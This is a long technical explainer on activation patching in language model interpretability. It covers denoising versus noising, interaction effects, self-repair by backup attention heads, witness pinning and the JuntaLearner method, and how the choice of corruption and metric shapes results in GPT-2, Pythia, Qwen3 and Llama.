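Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads in importance by denoising but only twelfth by noising. Restoring its output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, since other heads then make up for much of the loss. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, and corrupting it in the clean run improves the model's answer. Someone who used noising alone would conclude that this head, one of the three main name movers, harms the task. Such reversals also occur in epidemiology. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues cite research in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote infection with *Helicobacter pylori* in younger people and to prevent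 it in older ones.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Ranking heads by the effect of noising puts all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit. Ranking by denoising puts only one of the nine in the top 26, head 5.5, which is 19th with an effect of 0.020. Denoising alone would therefore identify the heads that write "Mary" but miss nearly all the heads that determine which name to write.

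The paper's explanation, that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for these heads to detect, can't be complete, because denoising restores the output a head had on the clean prompt, where the name was repeated. The more likely obstacle is the name that the name movers find when they attend to the right position. The restored signal can steer them there, but the corrupted prompt has a different name in that position, so attending to it does not help "Mary" against "John". Restoring a name mover works because its output already contains "Mary".

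For the negative name movers, the authors suggest that other heads partly counteract the harm when the input is clean. Consistent with this, head 10.7 does less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one. The interaction for head 11.10 is very small, so the evidence for this pattern comes largely from head 10.7.

All of these figures are averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are precise, but they may describe individual prompts poorly.

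### AND gates, OR gates and what they leave out

In the toy circuits by which Heimersheim and Nanda explained the gap between denoising and noising, C needs either both A and B (AND) or just one of them (OR). Putting a working output at 1 and a failed one at 0, the formula gives:

| | Denoising one component | Noising one component | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |

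They also give a toy example of how a head can interact with its own bypass. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" as follows. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises "Prize" if both words are present there. The embedding of "Peace" reaches the neuron through the residual stream, so it belongs to the head's bypass. If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head has no effect, while corrupting it in the clean run stops the model from answering "Prize". If a random word replaces only "Nobel", the bypass is the same in both runs, so $\delta_B$ is zero and the head has its full effect whether it is restored or corrupted.

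Heads 5.5 and 3.0 behave much like parts of an AND gate, and head 9.9 roughly like part of an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda expected AND structures where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where a backup exists. Heads 9.6 and 10.7 fit neither gate. Losing a component of an OR gate never helps, but losing head 9.6 improves the answer. Head 10.7 has a positive interaction, as in an AND gate, but it harms the task in both directions.

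The sign of an interaction alone is a poor guide to mechanism. A negative interaction can occur because the head has a backup or is one, but also because later layers respond less to the same signal when they already have plenty of evidence. A single head's interaction covers everything else in the model, so identifying which other heads are involved requires further experiments that patch several of them together.

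### The gap left by severed MLPs

The severing experiments raise the same problem in a less obvious form. Meng and colleagues read the gap between the ordinary and the severed effect of a restored state as a sign of what the later MLPs contribute. Let $s$ be the restored state and $m$ the outputs with which the later MLPs respond to it, with $s'$ and $m'$ for the values in the corrupted run. Then

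$$\text{ordinary effect} = Y(s,m) - Y(s',m'), \qquad \text{severed effect} = Y(s,m') - Y(s',m')$$

$$\text{gap} = Y(s,m) - Y(s,m')$$

The state is clean in both terms of the gap, so the gap is a noising effect that starts from the restored run instead of the clean run. It measures what the MLPs' responses add given a restored state. Alone, the responses would add $Y(s',m) - Y(s',m')$, which differs from the gap by an interaction between the state and the MLPs.

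To see how large the difference could be, suppose the MLPs at "le" retrieve the city, which gives 5 units of evidence for "Seattle", and an attention head then carries it to "downtown". The head decides how much to attend to "le" by reading the building's name from the restored state. Let it give "le" 90% of its attention if the state is clean and 10% if the state is corrupted:

| State at "le" | MLPs at "le" | Evidence reaching "downtown" |
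|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Frozen | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| Clean | Frozen | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Corrupted | As in the restored run | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Clean | Respond | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

The MLP outputs alone produce an effect of only 0.5, and the other 4 units require both the retrieved city and a state that attracts attention. The severed effect is 0 and the gap is 4.5, which would attribute the whole effect to the MLPs.

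The gap between the ordinary and severed effects is still the right measure of how much the effect of early states depends on later MLPs, since it disappears when the MLPs cannot respond. But the state's direct route may contribute more than the severed effect, because the gap also includes any interaction between that route and the MLPs. The severed effect and the gap always add up to the ordinary effect, so a plot of the two curves does not show the interaction separately, and it is counted as part of the MLPs' contribution by default.

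An experimenter could separate the interaction with one more run that starts from the corrupted prompt, leaves the state at "le" corrupted, and adds the MLP outputs stored from the ordinary restored run. If the result were close to the gap, the MLPs' contribution would hardly depend on the restored state. Some difference is likely even if the evidence adds up, because Meng and colleagues measured probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the evidence.

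### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue against looking for a measure without interaction. Ranking heads by denoising removes interaction as they define it, but it also drops the heads that detect the repeated name, without which the circuit doesn't work. They believe that only an exhaustive search over combinations of components could be guaranteed to control for interaction, which is infeasible in large models. So they recommend measuring interaction and reporting it as a finding.

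Ikram and VanderWeele object to treating mediated interaction as a statistical nuisance. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, which makes this a mediated interaction. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the gonads, and the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, which makes this a pure indirect effect. The distinction matters to a doctor because stopping the reflux still helps after the inflammation has begun, while stopping the radiation after the gonads are damaged is too late to prevent infertility.

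Attention heads differ in a similar way. The output of head 9.9 favours "Mary" even when the rest of the prompt concerns other people, while the output of head 5.5 is useful only if the rest of the model is processing the original names. Detecting this difference requires patching in both directions. The extra compute is modest, because the same clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every component. If every head has already been patched in one direction, patching in the other takes one more run per head and prompt pair.

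In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also offer a score that combines both directions and is approximately the smaller of the two effects. A component or set of components scores well only if it is both necessary and sufficient. This would be a harsh standard for single heads. Head 5.5 would get about 0.02, although the circuit needs it, and head 9.9, which does more than any other head to write the answer, would get about 0.29. The score makes more sense for sets, as they use it, because a set can include the other components that a head needs to have an effect.

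## Backup components that hide an effect

Head 9.9 does more than any other head to write "Mary", yet corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The loss is small because other parts of the model compensate when the head stops working, which researchers call self-repair. A small noising effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Two rock-throwers

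In a standard example of the problem from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Comparing what happens with and without her throw therefore shows no effect on whether the bottle breaks, although her rock broke it. Philosophers call this preemption. If the two rocks arrive together and either would have been enough, they call it overdetermination, and the comparison shows no effect for either throw.

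Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that patching has the same blind spots, because it treats a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Two neurons that can each saturate a third form an OR gate, so a search that removes one neuron at a time may miss both. The two neurons may also have different functions. For example, one might respond to geographical terms and the other to political ones, and both would help the model predict a country's name on a narrow set of prompts. Testing more varied prompts could reveal the difference.

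Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination because a researcher who has found the primary cause can remove it and see what takes its place. Overdetermination has no primary cause to start from, so the researcher may have to search over sets of components. When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. He notes that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, in which case removing one still causes a measurable loss.

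### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across preemption while checking their circuit for missing heads. They knocked out all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the model without these heads, with the final state as the receiver, and found that heads that had made only slight direct contributions before were now the main direct contributors.

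From these they picked eight heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of these "backup name movers" (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 prefers the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second. After the knockout, the negative name movers did less harm, and head 10.7 began to help.

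Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single part.

### Measurements of self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as Chinchilla. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave it factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each layer's attention and MLP in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the model's preferred answer when passed straight to the final prediction. The second was how much that score changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts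 and recomputed everything after it, which is a form of noising.

McGrath and colleagues expected noising to do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct effect, because it can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it did less damage, and outside the late layers the two measures were poorly correlated. To find out why, they compared every layer's direct effect before and after removing one attention layer. In their examples, such as the removal of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more after the removal, while other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs that had been lowering the preferred answer's score now lowered it less. They named the phenomenon after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They concede that the name exaggerates, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and on average the model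 still loses something.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead, and used general text rather than factual prompts. Their main experiment covered a million tokens of the text on which Pythia-1B was trained, and they repeated it on models of other families and sizes. They defined self-repair as

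$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score when they replace the head's output, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. A head's average repair rate is therefore a poor predictor of repair on any particular prompt. Some heads in Pythia-410M, including at least one with substantial direct effects, showed no clear relationship between direct effect and damage.

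Rushing and Nanda even found self-repair in the last layer of Pythia models, where no attention head or MLP comes later. What remains is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so replacing it tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, and everything that is left counts for more. With $S$ for the factor before the replacement and $S'$ for the factor after it,

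$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then changes the score by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$ instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on all of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with zeros. By one estimate, normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

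Rushing and Nanda trace another part of this compensation to a few MLP neurons, different ones for different prompts, that normally erase some of what a head writes. When the head writes less, these neurons erase less. It is unclear why training produces this compensation. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that each layer refines the prediction it receives, in which case later layers would correct an earlier error wherever it came from.

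### Holding later components fixed

A toy model shows how a path-specific effect can measure what a backup component hides. On a clean prompt, a primary head contributes 3 units of evidence for the right answer. A later backup head contributes nothing while the primary head works, but 2.7 units if the primary head's contribution is missing. On the corrupted prompt, neither head contributes any evidence for this answer.

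| Run on the clean prompt | Primary | Backup | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing corrupted | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Primary corrupted, backup responds | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Primary corrupted, backup frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup corrupted | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Noising the primary gives 0.3. Freezing the backup at its clean value closes the route through it and leaves only the primary's direct contribution, which is 3. If $M$ is a component and $W$ is everything after it, including the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda's self-repair is the difference between the outputs of the two runs:

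$$\text{self-repair} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Here that is $2.7 - 0 = 2.7$. The comparison resembles the one between ordinary and severed traces, except that the frozen MLPs in those experiments mostly seemed to help the restored state, whereas the frozen component here makes up for a loss.

Wang and colleagues were able to find the name movers because their path patching freezes all other heads, so later heads cannot compensate for a corrupted name mover. Head 9.6 was among the most important heads in the model by this measure, but it ranks 142nd of 144 under ordinary noising, which lets the later heads respond.

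But in the toy example, removing the primary from the working model would cause a loss of only 0.3, so the frozen run's estimate of 3 would badly overstate the effect. The frozen run also combines a missing primary with a backup that behaves as it would if the primary were present, a state the network never produces by itself. You also can't tell from its result that the backup exists.

Freezing later components also blocks the ones that transmit the effect. The S-inhibition heads change the answer by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing every later head removes most of their effect along with any compensation. To block only the compensation, an experimenter has to know which later components produce it. Those components are obvious in the toy model, but in a large network they are usually what the experimenter is trying to find.

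### Causal links that do not chain

Compensation also makes it risky to join separate causal links into a chain. Mueller illustrates this with another example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, because the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

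Path-specific effects can separate influences that cancel out in the total effect. Suppose a boulder falls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder's total effect on survival is zero because ducking cancels its direct effect, which would be fatal. Holding the hiker's posture at what it would have been without the boulder isolates that direct effect. Similarly, a neuron A may strongly affect a neuron B, and B may strongly affect the answer, while A has almost no effect on the answer because it also triggers something that counteracts B.

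The links do chain if every route from A to the answer passes through B and A can bring B to any value B can take. This will rarely hold for single neurons or heads, because many routes bypass them. The whole residual stream after a layer is such a bottleneck, but it is much harder to interpret than a head.

Wang and colleagues' version of path patching avoids the false inference, because it measures each connection by its effect on the final answer. But this requirement also has a drawback: it can leave out a component's inputs. Mueller shows this with a circuit he and others found in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The circuit continues a list such as "1, 2, 3" with "4". Its units are features, which are directions in the activations that a separately trained network identifies and that are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature in layer 3 promotes the next number,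 but it had no inputs in the circuit, because the search had kept only earlier features that affected the answer strongly enough.

Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output measure, and the missing steps appeared. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect lists of numbers, and those in the layer after that detect increasing sequences. But keeping every local link would make the graph too large to read, and some links reflected quirks of the prompts, such as numbers in citations. He recommends keeping some local links and reading each edge as a claim about only the two components it joins, without assuming that the first affects everything downstream.

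### Heads corrupted together

Group knockouts can reveal backups without freezing anything. In the toy model, corrupting the primary costs 0.3, corrupting the backup costs nothing, and corrupting both costs 3. The 2.7 that the separate effects leave out is a cross-interaction. In general, let $N(A)$ be the loss from corrupting a set of components $A$ in the clean run. For two sets,

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = N(A \cup B) - N(A) - N(B)$$

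The cross-interaction is the change in $B$'s noising effect when $A$ is already corrupted. It is positive when each set matters more without the other, as with a primary and its backup, and negative when each depends on the other. The interaction between a single component and its bypass has no such term, because only one component is patched.

In larger groups, every subset of two or more components has its own cross-interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the loss from corrupting a group is the sum of its members' separate noising effects and all these cross-interactions. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions, so 26 separate scores are not enough to predict the effect of knocking out the whole group unless most of the cross-interactions are small.

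In GPT-2, corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on 1,000 prompt pairs, while corrupting only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. So the model did worse with the other 118 heads intact than with no heads intact, and this was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Corrupting only those 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is about −2.5. The other heads help when the circuit works and push the model towards the wrong name when it does not. If the intact logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, corrupting every head left the model nearly indifferent between the names, while corrupting only the circuit left it preferring "John".

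Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also tested whether each backup name mover matters more once the three name movers are corrupted. The last column of the table is the cross-interaction, and the column before it is the sum of the other two:

| Head | Behaviour | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
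| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to second "John" | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Prefers first "John" | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

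Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers gain very little. When restored in the corrupted run, the four heads rank between 4th and 12th of 144, so their clean outputs already favour "Mary". They therefore don't seem to be backups that are inactive in the clean run, since restoring the clean output of an inactive head would have no effect.

Head 11.2 has the largest gain in the table. It harms the answer in the intact model but helps it once the name movers are removed. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, changes even more, from −1.249 to +0.27, an increase of about 1.5 that exceeds the eight backups' gains combined. Much of the compensation in this circuit may therefore come from heads that stop harming the answer, as with the MLP neurons that erase less. Rushing and Nanda likewise cite work that attributes part of the backup behaviour to copy suppression, in which a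 head lowers the score of a token that earlier components have predicted.

These figures are compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects with other heads frozen and replaced the name movers' outputs with averages. In the newer experiment, the remaining heads' outputs can change when one backup is corrupted, so the other backups may compensate for it. Testing the four together would show whether their combined effect increases.

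Cross-interactions can also distinguish roles that a single head's score does not. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with their own bypasses, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The S-inhibition heads rely on the heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 pairs between them are negative. All the pairs between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are positive. For instance, without head 8.6, head 10.7 does half as much harm (0.62 instead of 1.25).

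MLPs can also act as backups for each other. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", corrupting MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and corrupting MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The researchers who first described this circuit saw its early MLPs mainly as a chain, without a link from MLP 1 to MLP 2. If each MLP only fed the next, losing one would make the other matter less, so this positive cross-interaction suggests that their functions overlap.

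### Pinning witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues combine freezing with group knockouts. They borrow the idea of a witness from the study of actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event. A witness is a fact about what happened that we hold fixed while imagining that the cause was absent. For example, suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives, which reveals the effect of her throw.

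In a network, the witnesses are the pinned components $W$ downstream of a patched set $M$. In the noising direction, the effect is

$$N(M; W) = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

If $W$ contained every later component, this would be the frozen effect described earlier. It is rarely clear which components to pin, so the method averages over many random choices. In each draw, it selects a set of components to patch, pins some of the components downstream of that set, and lets the rest respond.

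In the indirect-object circuit, the ordinary noising scores are 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. With witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The second ranking matches the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because pinning later heads prevents the compensation that had hidden the name movers' effect. A harder test would be a circuit whose primary heads were unknown beforehand.

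### Searching over sets with JuntaLearner

Averaging over enough sets to score every head separately is too slow for a large model, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It gives every candidate head an inclusion score, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ highest heads as the set to patch. Do this several times to get several sets.
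2. For each set, choose a fixed share of the heads downstream of it as witnesses. The share can be zero.
3. Corrupt the set, pin the witnesses, recompute the rest and measure the loss.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the loss larger.

The sets shrink during training; in GPT-2 small, they go from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets are likely to contain both a primary component and its backup, which makes their joint effect visible, and smaller sets help identify which components matter. The final ranking uses the gradients recorded during training rather than the inclusion scores, because the optimiser rescales its updates and the scores therefore no longer reflect the size of each effect.

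Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much behaviour a circuit retains when all other heads are corrupted (faithfulness) and how much is lost when the circuit itself is corrupted ("kill"). A third measure, "net", subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. They averaged each over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits:

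| Ranking of heads | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely outperforms noising one head at a time, which ignores cross-interactions. Tuning widens the lead, but the tuned results use the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task and model, while exact noising has nothing to tune. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on large models, since the compute needed for training doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner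 was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

The witnesses contribute less than the method's motivation suggests. None of the three default settings pins any witnesses, so they don't affect the results in the second row of the table. In a statistical model that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues fitted to their training runs, pinning all eligible heads lowers all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but only by about half a standard deviation of the estimate. Starting with large sets and shrinking them does better than training on single heads throughout, but by less than one standard deviation on every measure.

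One reason may be that the tests hold no components fixed. A ranking learned with later heads frozen favours heads that contribute directly, but whether an intervention "kills" a behaviour also depends on how the remaining heads compensate when they are free to change. A backup head can therefore matter as much as the head it replaces when the goal is to switch a behaviour off.

On Qwen3, the best net scores on all five tasks came from configurations that pinned witnesses, although pinning generally lowered kill and faithfulness in that model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, so avoiding them spares the other tasks, but they did not test this. Their main experiments covered only attention heads, so they leave out the kind of compensation between MLPs found in GPT-2.

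## How the corrupted input and the metric change the result

A patching effect is a difference between two runs, so it can only pick up what differs between them. If the corrupted prompt keeps some piece of information, a component that carries only that piece has an effect of zero, however much the model relies on it. Researchers use four main kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
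|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on some embeddings | Much of the information in those tokens, including what kind of word they are | The other tokens and the layout of the prompt |
| A matched counterfactual prompt | The details in which the two prompts differ | Everything the prompts share, such as grammar |
| The component's mean output over many prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | Whatever is constant across them |
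| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing from that component |

A matched prompt also adds something, because it contains evidence for a different answer.

### Any number, or this number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared noise with a matched prompt on "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small usually continues with a somewhat larger number, which requires two pieces of information, that a number belongs there and roughly how large it should be.

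They let one attention head at a time work from a counterfactual input while the rest of the model kept the original. The counterfactual was either the same prompt with noise on N or the same prompt with a different number. Without any intervention, the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. The interventions had these effects:

| Heads given the counterfactual | Chance of a number, noise on N | Chance of a number, different N |
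|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise destroys that information, but a different number preserves it. The first column shows whether a head helps the model expect a number at all, and the second shows whether it does so through the particular value of N.

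They also measured the KL divergence over numerical completions only, to see how far those predictions moved. For head 5.6, the two replacements had nearly the same effect, 0.006 with noise and 0.008 with a different number. For all heads together, the divergence was 0.883 with noise but 3.393 with a different number, so a matched prompt is not always the milder corruption. Presumably a different number makes the model predict, with some confidence, a number just above the wrong N, while noise only makes it less sure.

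Of all 144 heads, fewer were identified with the matched prompt than with noise. This may be because noise removes more information, or because it puts the network into states it has never been in, which disturbs heads that have little to do with the task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that without a known ground truth, we can't be sure which set of heads is closer to the real mechanism.

The indirect-object task offers a similar choice. The corrupted prompt can use three new names, which removes the repetition, or swap the two names, which keeps it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues report that with swapped names, noising would rank all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with new names. These heads help detect the repetition, which the swap hardly changes. Denoising and noising agree better when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar,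 but similar prompts also hide more of the circuit.

### The strength and shape of noise

Meng and colleagues checked whether their traces depended on their choice of noise, which had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. With only one standard deviation, the total effect became very small, which left little to trace. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations worked but gave smaller effects, as one would expect, because its standard deviation is about 1.7 times that of the embeddings.

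The more surprising check used noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This noise should have about the same overall variance as the weak noise that failed, yet it disrupted the model enough for tracing. The direction of the noise therefore seems to matter as well as its size, although the non-zero mean may explain part of the difference.

Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat, because the model lost part of the relation between subject and answer, but they stayed concentrated at the last subject token. The location of the early site therefore doesn't depend on that token being the last one corrupted.

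These checks all vary the noise, but none replaces the Space Needle with another building. On the number prompts, that kind of replacement changed the result. The early site may include states that help the model recognise that the subject is a building, and noise cannot separate those from states that identify which building it is.

Noise can also favour a particular answer. Rai and Ganguly found this in their classifier, which separates top-quark jets from background jets. At every level of Gaussian noise they tried, from 0.05 to 2 times the natural standard deviation, the classifier labelled the jets as background with high confidence. They attribute this to the narrow range of jets in the training data, which leaves any noisy jet unlike the training examples. For each of the six heads, the effect had the same sign under two other corruptions, one that mixed particles between real jets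 and one that exchanged whole jets.

If noise on a building's name likewise pushes a language model towards some other city, part of the indirect effect of restoring a state comes from undoing that push. The corrupted vectors that severing adds cause the same problem.

### Means and zeros

Zero is an arbitrary reference point for most components. For example, a head might add 5 to some direction of the residual stream on every prompt, and a later bias might subtract 5. Moving the constant from the head into the bias gives a second model with exactly the same outputs. Setting the head's output to zero shifts the stream by 5 in the first model but doesn't change it in the second. Replacing the head's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt has no effect in either model, because the head's output is the same on both prompts.

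The mean removes this dependence on constants, but it may be a value that never occurs. For example, a head that writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues therefore replaced activations in the indirect-object circuit with those from an actual corrupted prompt. They point out that no input produces the averaged activation, so using it would leave their pure effects and interactions undefined.

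Network 1 from the earlier examples shows what goes wrong when closed edges carry means. If the inputs 0 and 2 are equally common, $A$ is 0 or 4, with a mean of 2. The function $f_1(A) = A^2$ returns 0 or 16, with a mean of 8. But recomputing $f_1$ from the mean of $A$ gives

$$f_1(2) = 4 \neq 8$$

The output of $f_1$ would fall from 8 to 4 even though the input hasn't changed, and this fall would look like an effect. A baseline taken from a single run avoids this problem because recomputing any node from its stored inputs returns its stored value. Running the model on an averaged input also avoids it, but an average of two words' embeddings is a strange input.

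Replacing activations with means or with values from individual corrupted prompts may make little difference in practice. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compared the two for the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a second year that is later than the first. All six pairwise cross-interactions kept their sign. The interaction between MLPs 1 and 2 fell from 0.216 with means to 0.194 with individual prompts, and that between MLPs 2 and 3 fell from 0.134 to 0.087. This was a favourable case for agreement, because both replacements came from the same narrow set of prompts, in which the first year always ended in "01".

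### Activations that no prompt produces

Path-specific patching is especially likely to create unnatural states, because components that read the same residual stream receive values from different prompts. Attention heads are sensitive to this because they compare a query with a key. For example, a head might attend to a token when its key carries the same label as the query, for any label the two share. Suppose the match score is 6 on both the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, where both labels have changed. With one competing token whose score is 0, the head gives the right token 99.8% of its attention in either run. If we patch only the route into the query, the labels disagree, the score might fall to 0, and attention would drop to 50%. Patching only the route into the key does the same. Each route has a large effect on its own, although the head attends to the same token in both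 normal runs and patching the two routes together leaves its attention unchanged.

These effects show that the head compares two labels, but not that it attends differently on the two prompts.

Patching a single direction within a component raises a related problem. Researchers do this because one component can carry several signals, each along its own direction. Consider a layer with three neurons, whose values on input $x$ are $(x, x, 0)$, and an output that adds the first neuron to twice the third. The second neuron varies with the input but nothing reads it. The third could affect the output but never varies. With a clean input of 2 and a corrupted input of 0, noising gives:

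| Patched in the clean run | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 2, 0) | 2 |
| First neuron | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Second and third neurons | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| The direction (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | 0 |

On normal inputs, only the first neuron affects the output. Patching the direction (0, 1, 1) has exactly the same effect as patching that neuron, because it converts variation in the unused second neuron into activity in the normally silent third one. Patching the second and third neurons completely has no effect. So part of a component can seem to carry the whole signal even when patching a larger part that contains it doesn't change the output.

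GPT-2 small has such a direction in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Gradient descent can find it by searching for a direction that changes which of the two names the model picks. When the patch comes from a prompt with the names in the opposite order, patching along this direction lowers the logit difference by about 1.3, while patching all of the MLP's neurons raises it by about 0.4. The same search finds an even stronger direction in an MLP with random weights, so the effect depends more on the MLP's position in the model than on what it has learned.

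Whether to call this an illusion is partly a matter of judgement. The patch controls the model's answer, largely through a vector similar to the one the name movers normally read, so it works for someone who only wants to steer the model. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model itself uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names. To avoid this mistake, it helps to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to compare the patched activations with those on ordinary prompts. In the toy layer, the third neuron's value of −1 would reveal the problem.

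A mixed state is not misleading merely because it is unusual. A direction that no later module reads can take any value without harm.

### The width of a window

When several layers are patched at once, the width of the window also affects the result. Meng and colleagues used ten-layer windows, so the MLP peak they reported at layer 17 comes from patching layers 13 to 22 together. An effect confined to layer 20 would appear in all ten windows centred on layers 15 to 24, so the map would show a broad hump.

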